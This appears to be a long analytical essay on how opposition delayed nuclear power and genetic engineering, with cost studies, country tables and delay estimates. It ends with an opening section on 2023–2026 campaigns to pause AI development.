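Opponents of nuclear power have won bans that cover whole countries, while a union could keep a machine out of only one trade. Austria never switched on the reactor it had finished by 1978, and Italy has had no working nuclear plant since 1990. Resistance caused both delays, which count as durable because they have lasted more than 20 years. The effect of resistance is harder to judge in the United States. Utilities there did not start building any reactor between 1978 and 2013 that they later completed, but weak demand for electricity, competing fuels and poor management explain much of that gap.

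### One way of making electricity

Navies use reactors to drive submarines, and hospitals use isotopes made in them. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, also recommends reactors for industrial heat, desalination and synthetic fuel (*World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*, 2026). But almost all commercial reactors exist to make electricity, which their customers can also get from coal, gas, dams, wind or sunlight. Electricity meets Bekar and colleagues' criteria for a general-purpose technology, but nuclear power does not, because the criteria include having no close substitute.

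Countries that rejected reactors could therefore keep using electricity, the general-purpose technology. Austria and Italy ran their factories on electricity from other kinds of power stations and from imports. Still, nuclear power was a much bigger target for resistance than the ribbon loom. It supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and 9% in 2025.

### Building programmes in five countries

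Soviet engineers connected the first reactor to an electricity grid in June 1954, and Britain opened the first full-scale station two years later. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) counts 363 reactors in 1985, including 90 in the United States and 43 in France.

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled about half of them, including every one ordered after 1974. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, reports that American reactors from the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. In 2013 utilities started building four more. They abandoned two in South Carolina in 2017, after spending $9 billion. The other two, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14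 billion.

France decided in 1974, after the oil crisis, to make most of its electricity from nuclear power. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the plan without a parliamentary debate. Large protests followed but stopped few plants, and reactors now supply about 70% of French electricity. French builders later became slower, taking 17 years to finish a reactor at Flamanville, which they connected to the grid in December 2024.

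In Germany, local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the movement that grew out of such protests helped found the Green Party. No company started building a reactor in Germany after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided around 2000 to phase out existing reactors. Angela Merkel's government postponed the phase-out in 2010, then sped it up in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

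South Korea first bought large foreign reactors and later developed its own design, with one utility in charge of all the reactors. It aimed to get 60% of its electricity from nuclear power but stalled at about 30% after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts.

China started late and now builds more reactors than any other country. According to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*, China had 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction in September 2026, but the operable ones supplied only 5% of its electricity. pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) reports that 51 of the 104 reactors that started up worldwide over two decades were in China. The rest of the world closed 48 more reactors than it opened.

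### How opponents could raise the cost of a reactor

Opponents could make a reactor more expensive even when they failed to stop it. An American utility needed a permit to build a plant and a licence to run it, and opponents could demand a public hearing at both stages. Before construction, they could challenge the site. In 1964, local campaigners forced a utility to give up a plant planned at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco.

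Opponents could also sue the regulator. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh the environmental effects of each plant it licensed. The commission then licensed almost no plants for about 18 months while it rewrote its procedures.

Safety rules also changed during construction, partly because of public pressure and partly because engineers were finding real hazards. A contractor might have to tear out finished pipework and reinstall it to a new standard. Workers on other parts of the plant then had to wait.

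Opponents had a last chance to stop a plant when it needed an operating licence. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant in the 1980s, but the county and the state refused to help plan an evacuation. The plant cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

Delay was expensive because a utility paid interest for years before it had any electricity to sell. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost *C*, meaning its cost without interest, and the utility spends this evenly over *T* years at an interest rate *r*. By opening day the total is

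$$C\,\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

At 10% interest, a six-year project costs 1.37 times *C* and a twelve-year project 1.93 times. Doubling the construction time therefore adds 41% to the cost, even if the builders do no extra work. At 4% interest, it adds only 14%. Interest rates were very high around 1980, so a lawsuit that delayed construction added far more to the cost then than it would have when rates were low.

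Two studies suggest that local politics affected construction costs and times. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with pro-environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants did not. High wages or land prices would probably have raised the cost of both. Construction times lengthened in the West but stayed short in East Asia, and *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) attributes part of the difference to how much independence local governments had.

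### Regulation and poor management

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants to find out why costs rose. Reactors became 115% more expensive each time their total capacity doubled, whereas engineers usually expect a technology to get cheaper by a fixed percentage with each doubling. In three of the four standard designs the study followed separately, the first plant was the cheapest, so the increase was not just due to utilities switching to more complicated designs.

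Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. A government-funded cost database lists many causes, including the spread of safety rules, constant redesign and low morale.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with the work, and another 30% to research and redesign. Most of the rest came from workers getting less done for other reasons. Workers had said in interviews that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools or materials were missing or crews were in each other's way.

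The 30% attributed to safety interference probably understates regulation's total effect, because safety goals also influenced the redesign. The containment building is only 3–4% of a plant's cost. But if regulation caused 30% of the ninefold rise that Heninger reports, then without it, reactors from the late 1970s would still have cost more than six times as much as those from the 1960s.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, reached a similar figure by another route. They compared engineers' cost models of two American plants from 1987, one well run and one typical. The typical plant took 98 months instead of 72 and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. They then estimated who had caused the difference:

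| Responsible party | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

By this estimate, the regulator added about three and a half months. The shares depend heavily on assumptions about how competent each party was, and the calculation uses a 4% interest rate, far below the rates of the 1980s. A larger problem is that both plants faced the rules of 1987, so anything regulation added to every plant appears in both models and cancels out.

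Not all of the regulator's share counts as organized resistance either. Heninger could not tell whether activists had deliberately used regulation to stop new plants or whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator in 1975, had no reason to care what the plants cost.

### The dispute over costs in other countries

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. It found that the United States was unusual, because costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell in South Korea. It concluded that reactors do not inevitably become more expensive. If costs had risen everywhere, the cause would probably have been something in the technology rather than American politics.

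Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest and so hide the cost of slow construction. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national utility and had not been independently audited. They also thought the French figures were more than 30% too low once interest was included.

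Costs rose almost everywhere, as the critics say, so American opponents are unlikely to have caused the whole increase. But costs rose much faster in the United States, as Lovering and colleagues point out. Opposition and regulation could explain some of that difference, as could the number of American utilities, many of which built only one or two plants.

Management mattered even under the same national rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the study, mentions that St Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build, even though it was under construction in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

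Vogtle's reactors have the same American design as those at Sanmen, in China. The first Sanmen reactor took nine years, from the start of construction in 2009 to its connection to the grid in 2018. The first Vogtle reactor took ten years, only one year longer, although opponents had far more ways to obstruct construction in the United States. Builders in both countries were struggling with a new design and its suppliers.

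### Weak demand and cheap gas

Americans used about 7% more electricity each year until 1973, and utilities ordered reactors expecting this to continue. After the oil crisis, growth fell to less than half that rate. If it had stayed at 7%, the country would have used about three times as much electricity in 2000 as it did. Utilities had ordered more power stations than they needed, so they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of the nuclear cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

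Some estimates of how much nuclear power opponents prevented don't account for this drop in demand. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) start from an American goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000 and argue that Three Mile Island ended the industry's growth. But 1,000 large reactors would have produced nearly twice as much electricity as all American power stations generated in 2000, so most of them would have had no customers.

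Cheap gas was the other obstacle. AI Impacts quotes 2020 estimates that electricity from a new American nuclear plant would cost $129–198 per megawatt-hour, compared with $65–159 for coal and $44–73 for gas. If American companies could build reactors as cheaply as South Korean ones, nuclear electricity would cost about $60. That would beat most coal plants but not gas. So after fracking made gas cheap, from about 2008, American utilities had little financial reason to choose reactors, even at South Korean prices.

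### Chernobyl and the fossil-fuel lobby

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was a much worse accident than Three Mile Island. Makarin and colleagues tested its effect on the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. In simplified form, their regression is

$$y_{it}=\beta\,\text{Post}_t+\Gamma X_{it}+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where *y* is the change in the number of working reactors in country *i* in year *t*, Post is 1 after Chernobyl, *X* covers national income or the country's existing trend, and γ removes fixed differences between countries. With these controls, growth fell by 1.0 to 1.2 reactors a year in the average democracy and by about 0.3 elsewhere.

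The regression attributes every change after 1986 to Chernobyl. But the price of oil had roughly halved in the months before the accident, and gas was getting cheaper too. American utilities had placed their last reactor orders in 1978, so the US fleet would have stopped growing by the 1990s even without the accident. France, also a democracy, kept opening reactors until 1999.

Makarin and colleagues have better evidence on who used the Chernobyl accident against nuclear power. They matched fossil-fuel companies' donations to members of Congress with votes on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members who had received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, and the change was concentrated in close votes. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely than other members to speak against nuclear power.

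Comin and Hobijn had to infer lobbying by producers of an older technology from the political system, but these records show it more directly. Donors may also have sought out politicians who were already changing their minds. The lobby could not have caused the collapse in US orders, which came first, though it may have made a recovery harder. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, adds that the slowdown in democracies was worse in countries with large fossil fuel reserves.

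### How long opponents delayed nuclear power

Austria and Italy gave up reactors they had already paid for, which cost studies can't explain. In November 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters opposed opening the finished plant at Zwentendorf, and parliament then banned nuclear power. Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990, including one at Caorso that was less than ten years old at the time of the vote. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, three months after Fukushima.

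| Country | Start of the gap | End of the gap | Longest delay resistance could explain by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1978, referendum | None yet | 48 years |
| Italy | 1987, referendum | None yet | 39 years |
| Germany, new reactors | 1982, last construction start | None yet | 44 years |
| Germany, existing reactors | 2011, first closures after Fukushima | None yet | 15 years |
| United States, new reactors | 1978, last start before the gap | 2013 | 35 years |

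Friction can hardly explain the Austrian and Italian cases, because both countries had reactors ready to run. In Germany, opponents clearly caused the closures after 2011, but those are too recent to count as durable. Opponents had less influence on the end of construction in 1982, because demand was also weak and coal was plentiful. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage. The estimated benefit from avoided accidents and waste was about $0.2 billion.

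Resistance may have delayed American nuclear power by less than 20 years. Utilities had more power stations than they needed for most of the 1980s, so they would probably have ordered few reactors before about 1990 even without opponents. If cheap gas or bad management caused more than three of the 23 years of delay between 1990 and 2013, resistance caused less than 20. The delay it caused could still be durable, but only if opposition and the rules it encouraged were the main reason reactors stayed expensive.

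Opponents may also have delayed advances in reactor technology, since they were strongest in the country that had led the industry. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that building fewer plants slowed the fall in costs, and Poberejsky and Gex argue that Three Mile Island held back research in nuclear physics. The first argument fits poorly with the American record, in which costs rose as companies built more plants. Meanwhile, France, Russia, South Korea and later China kept building and developing reactors. Nobody has shown how much opposition delayed the best designs.

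### Delays to nuclear weapons programmes

Governments have also tried to delay nuclear weapons in other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire them, and exporters agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated in 2012 that successful weapons programmes took about 7 years on average if they began before 1970 and about 17 years if they began later. Controls could explain up to all ten years of the difference, but Hymans mainly blamed bad management by the governments running the programmes. His averages also leave out countries that gave up, as South Korea and Taiwan did under American pressure. Sabotage probably gained less time. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, became public in 2010. American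 officials told *The New York Times* that the operation had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but the researcher Ivanka Barzashka concluded in 2013 that it had caused little or no delay, because Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing.

### The revival of 2025–26

Political opposition to nuclear power has weakened in several countries. The World Nuclear Association reports that 38 countries have endorsed a goal of tripling world capacity between 2020 and 2050, and that policy changed quickly in Sweden and Belgium. Japan, which shut all its reactors after Fukushima, had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. In the United States, President Trump signed four executive orders in May 2025 to speed up licensing and construction. Many American environmentalists now support nuclear power, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear energy revival fueled by growing embrace by the Left* (2026).

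Demand has also returned. Technology companies want electricity for data centres, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists them among the main backers of new American reactors. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor's owner closed it in 2019 because it was losing money and now plans to restart it. *The axis of US decline* reports that in May 2026 the chemical company Dow and the reactor developer X-energy cleared an environmental review for four small reactors in Texas. Utilities and their customers became interested again when demand rose, which supports the view that weak demand had been a large part of the problem.

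So far the revival has added very little capacity. The world's reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, only 35 more than in 2024. RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge* reports four new reactors and seven closures in 2025, for a net gain of 1.6 gigawatts, or about 0.4% of world capacity. The World Nuclear Association counts only three new reactors and attributes four of the closures to political decisions, three in Belgium and one in Taiwan. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia.

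The political delay is therefore ending in some countries, but new plants are still scarce. Germany and Austria have no plans to build reactors. Italy's government wants reactors again but has none under construction. An American reactor started in 2026 would open in 2036 if it took as long as Vogtle. To triple world capacity by 2050, builders would have to start about six times as many reactors a year by the mid-2030s as they do now.

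Opposition could also return. The Carnegie Endowment warns that communities may refuse new plants if they bear the risks and get few of the benefits, and some are already fighting the data centres. Lovering argues in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that imposing reactors from above is risky. Taiwan's authoritarian government built its nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s with little regard for local objections, and the democracy movement then took up the campaign against them. Taiwan closed its last working reactor in May 2025.

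## Genetic engineering, 1974–2026

Genetic engineers change an organism's DNA directly instead of by breeding. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar include biotechnology among their 24 general-purpose technologies, and its products range from medicines and crops to enzymes in washing powder. Scientists, campaigners and governments have tried to restrain genetic engineering in four main cases. Only European resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops clearly caused a durable delay. The scientists' 1974 moratorium lasted seven months, opposition delayed Golden Rice by less than 20 years, and the norm against editing human embryos mostly forbids something that nobody can yet do safely.

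### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but put off the experiment when colleagues objected. In 1974 another group copied frog genes in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how that experiment led scientists to fear that cancer or drug-resistance genes could escape from a laboratory, while entrepreneurs saw a business opportunity.

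On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it, although nobody inspected laboratories to check.

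About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists watching. Most agreed to resume genetic engineering experiments under strict guidelines that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the conference led to rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued in 1976. The NIH still forbade the most dangerous experiments.

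The US National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research in January 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. By then researchers had worked with recombinant DNA for years without a known case of harm. Government scientists had also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that this DNA infected mice far less easily than the virus did.

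The moratorium therefore delayed some experiments by seven months, and the rules that replaced it delayed the experiments they forbade by up to four and a half years. They delayed products even less. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to a British germ-warfare laboratory to work on the natural human insulin gene. The Californian company Genentech and its partners instead built the gene from chemicals, which the rules restricted much less, and made human insulin first. The insulin went on sale in the United States in the early 1980s.

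### Why biologists could stop, and why they restarted

Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and they relied on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen of Stanford had developed the most useful plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, and he asked anyone who wanted a copy to promise not to use it with tumour viruses. Most of the researchers depended on grants from a handful of public agencies. Once the NIH wrote rules, a biologist who broke them could lose funding for all their work.

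Even so, compliance was imperfect once labs were competing to be first. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco admitted that they had copied the rat insulin gene with a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

The pause also required little sacrifice. It covered a small share of experiments for a few months, and the scientists who proposed it expected to lift it themselves. They had a strong interest in doing so because their careers depended on the research. They also worried that politicians would step in if scientists did not act first. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the field, but none passed.

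In 1975 recombinant DNA had no losers of the kind Mokyr describes. Some scientists and local residents wanted the pause to continue, but no organized trade stood to gain from a permanent one.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers began planting GM soybeans and maize widely in 1996. The first shipments reached Europe that autumn, months after the British government had admitted that people could catch a fatal brain disease from beef. Greenpeace and other campaigners met the ships with protests, and by 1999 large supermarket chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food.

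A company needed bloc-wide approval to sell a GM seed in the European Union, and national governments voted on each application. The EU approved a maize called MON 810 in April 1998 and stopped approving new GM crops that October. In June 1999, five governments led by Denmark and France declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Those rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission, the EU's executive, allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn, ending a de facto moratorium that had lasted about five and a half years.

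The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" by refusing to decide on applications between 1999 and 2003. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. Several governments continued to ban MON 810 at home. French farmers planted about 22,000 hectares of it in 2007, roughly four times as much as the year before, and the French government banned it early in 2008. In 2015 the EU let countries opt out of growing approved GM crops without having to show a risk to health or the environment. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out for all or nearly all of their land.

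The result is a very large gap in area planted. These are figures for 2019 from ISAAA, a body that promotes agricultural biotechnology:

| Place | GM crops (million hectares) |
|---|---|
| United States | 71.5 |
| Brazil | 52.8 |
| Argentina | 24.0 |
| Canada | 12.5 |
| European Union (Spain and Portugal) | 0.1 |

The table overstates the effect of resistance because Europe grows little soya or cotton, and MON 810 is useful only where the corn borer, a moth, damages maize. Spain is a fairer comparison for other countries with corn borers. Its farmers could plant MON 810 from 1998 and were growing it on more than a tenth of their maize land by 2004. If farmers in those other countries would have reached that level at about the same time without resistance, their delay had passed 20 years by 2024 and is still growing.

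Government bans explain most of the delay in growing GM maize in Europe. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, by the campaign group GMWatch, instead attributes the near-absence of GM crops there to opposition from consumers and the market. That is plausible for bread or tomatoes but not for animal feed. European farmers import millions of tonnes of GM soya every year to feed their animals, and shops do not have to label the meat and milk as coming from GM-fed animals. Without the bans, a French farmer could have sold GM maize for feed in the same way.

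### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

Older GM crops usually carry a gene from another species. Newer methods such as CRISPR, which dates from 2012, let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM law covered plants made with such methods, so companies faced the same approval process as for older GM crops.

The EU has now reversed this for many gene-edited plants. The European Commission reports that Parliament and the member states adopted a new regulation on 17 June 2026. It came into force on 16 July but applies only from 17 July 2028. The ruling and the time it took to change the law will have delayed easier access for these plants by ten years.

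The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) divides plants made with these techniques into two categories. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as ordinary plants once officials have verified them, while those with more complex changes stay under the GM rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* adds that Parliament kept plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides out of the lighter category. Those traits, including the insecticide production found in MON 810, made the first GM crops profitable in the Americas.

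GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia is suing Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, and that German organic plant breeders have brought a separate case. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GM-free food industry, urges Austria to support Slovakia. The group objects that most gene-edited products will no longer need labels or tracing, which makes it hard for its members to guarantee GM-free food. Like the ribbon weavers, these producers have a business to protect. GMWatch's *Review 606* concedes that the industry won the fight over newer techniques but notes that it has not rolled back the restrictions on older GM crops that campaigners won in the 1990s.

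### Golden Rice

Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in countries where poor families eat little but rice. In January 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues described a GM rice whose grains contained beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The yellow grains became known as Golden Rice. Philippine regulators did not allow farmers to grow it until July 2021.

Technical problems caused much of that 21-year gap. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to do much good. In 2005 scientists at the seed company Syngenta produced one with up to 23 times as much. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow, which takes several years. They concentrated on one version of the inserted DNA, found in field trials that it lowered yields, and had to start again with another. In August 2013 protesters tore up a trial plot in the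 Philippines, but it was one of several, so the loss delayed the work only slightly.

Golden Rice's developers applied for Philippine approval in 2017. Regulators declared the rice safe to eat in 2019 and approved planting in 2021, four years after the application. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit in a case brought by Greenpeace, the farmers' group MASIPAG and others. The judges cited a lack of scientific consensus on safety, although food regulators in the United States, Canada and Australia had found no safety problem.

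Regulation may also have slowed the earlier, technical stage. Potrykus blamed regulation for most of the delay. Safety data for each version of the inserted DNA would cost millions of dollars, so the developers had to choose one early, before they knew how it would yield. On this view, regulation caused part of the time lost to the bad version. But even if we attribute all 16 years from 2005 to the approval in 2021 to regulation, breeding would have taken several of them anyway.

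The best-known estimate of the harm is from Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman's *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014). They estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay in the decade after 2002. To measure the opposition's power, they reasoned that a government will approve a crop once it thinks the benefits outweigh the costs, including the risk of a mistake it can't undo. Because India had not approved Golden Rice, they inferred that its government perceived costs at least as large as the benefits. They put those perceived costs at no less than $199 million a year.

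The main objection is that India had no Golden Rice to approve in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued that activists were not the main obstacle, because breeders had not yet produced a variety that yielded well. The $199 million figure also assumes that the government was weighing costs, when it had no finished product to consider. The estimate of harm per year of delay, roughly 140,000 years of healthy life, is more useful. A four-year approval process in India like the one in the Philippines would have meant losing about 560,000 of those years, provided that Indians had eaten as much of the rice as Wesseler and Zilberman assumed.

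### Heritable editing of human embryos

Doctors already use CRISPR to treat patients by editing cells that play no part in reproduction. Editing an embryo also changes the cells that later become eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit any mistake. In 2015, soon after CRISPR made embryo editing practical to attempt, a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organizer, called on scientists not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. Since then, the US Congress has attached a clause to each year's spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial with edited embryos.

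The norm did not prevent the first attempt. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later revealed a third child. He went to prison for three years. China then made implanting an edited embryo a crime (BioEdge, *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*), and no one has announced another such birth since He's case.

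Nobody yet knows how to edit human embryos safely. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others, a problem called mosaicism. Clinics can remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't tell whether the rest are healthy. Medical demand is also low, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. An analysis of 19 such diseases estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States would need editing instead.

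The pressure to go ahead with gene-edited babies comes from start-ups. In 2025 reporters identified three interested American companies: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, which advertises genes for height and intelligence. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which was testing its methods on cells in September, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the American ban does not apply.

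Academic research on embryos has also advanced. In 2026 a team at Columbia University reported editing human embryos, not intended for pregnancies, with a more precise method that avoids cutting both strands of DNA. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes the results as mixed. The team found no large deletions, but most of the edited embryos were mosaics. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, thought the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics.

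American biologists have less control over this work than they had over recombinant DNA in 1974. For three decades Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The Columbia team used money from a Czech institute, a Korean fund, a New York foundation and a genetic-testing company. The NIH could enforce its rules in 1976 because it was paying for the research, but it has no funding to withhold from this work.

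Others are trying to replace the informal norm with firmer restrictions. In July 2026 Japan's parliament made implanting an edited embryo punishable by up to 10 years in prison. Basic research remains legal if scientists submit their plans 60 days ahead, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Three gene and cell therapy organizations repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the case again in August. These organizations represent people who develop ordinary gene therapies, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that work.

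The norm has probably prevented some reckless attempts since 2018, but it can't yet have delayed a safe treatment by much. The fertility specialist Paula Amato, who now advises Preventive, said in 2025 that the technique would be ready in three to five years. The three organizations think the necessary research would take much more than a decade.

### Why farms waited while laboratories advanced

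| Restraint | Where it applied | Period | Longest delay resistance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Some experiments, worldwide | 1974–1975, a few until 1979 | 7 months; 4½ years for the few |
| GM crops | Farms in most of the EU | 1998 onwards | 28 years by 2026 |
| Gene-edited plants | EU | 2018–2028 | 10 years |
| Golden Rice | Philippines | 2005–2021, and again from 2024 | 16 years before approval |
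| Edited embryos | Pregnancies in many countries | 2018 onwards | 8 years by 2026 |

European governments restricted the planting of GM crops far more than the research behind them. From 1990 the EU had one law for genetic engineering inside laboratories and factories and another for releasing organisms into the environment. Campaigners concentrated on releases. The benefit of insulin from engineered bacteria was clear to diabetics, but shoppers gained little from maize that let farmers use less insecticide. European farmers could also do without GM seed because conventional seed still worked, just as Austria could do without its nuclear reactor.

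Medicine and farming use the same laboratory methods, so money for medical research continued to fund better methods for both. Emmanuelle Charpentier was working in Sweden when she and Jennifer Doudna published their CRISPR method in 2012. American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Seed companies earned their money in the Americas and moved research there. The German company BASF, for example, moved its plant biotechnology headquarters there in 2012.

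Wheat is an exception, because European resistance seems to have delayed genetically modified (GM) wheat on other continents too. Monsanto had a herbicide-tolerant wheat close to approval in North America but shelved it in 2004. Many American and Canadian farmers opposed it, fearing that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject their whole crop. Farmers in Argentina began selling the first commercial GM wheat, a drought-tolerant kind, only in about 2022, after their largest customer, Brazil, agreed to accept it. Importers' resistance could therefore have delayed the first commercial GM wheat anywhere by up to 18 years. The true figure is probably lower, since Monsanto also cited a shrinking market for the type of wheat it had modified.

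## Attempts to slow AI, 2023–2026

Campaigners, residents, unions and governments have tried since 2023 to slow AI or limit its use. It is too early to call any of the delays durable, since none could have lasted 20 years yet. Most have lasted days, weeks or months. The longest may be in China, where American export controls on chips could explain a delay of about seven months. Nothing has clearly delayed frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, by more than a few weeks.

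### Calls for a pause

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026).

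No major laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he criticized the letter and did not give it as the reason. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months. That probably had little to do with the letter, since OpenAI's competitors were still catching up and a large model takes many months to train and test.

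The campaign continued without the laboratories. Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, started an online group that became PauseAI, which had chapters in 15 countries by August 2026. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people signed, but no government imposed the ban, and neither OpenAI nor Meta gave up its explicit goal of building superintelligence. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2040*, a plan for governments and companies to hold off superintelligence until 2040.

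Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

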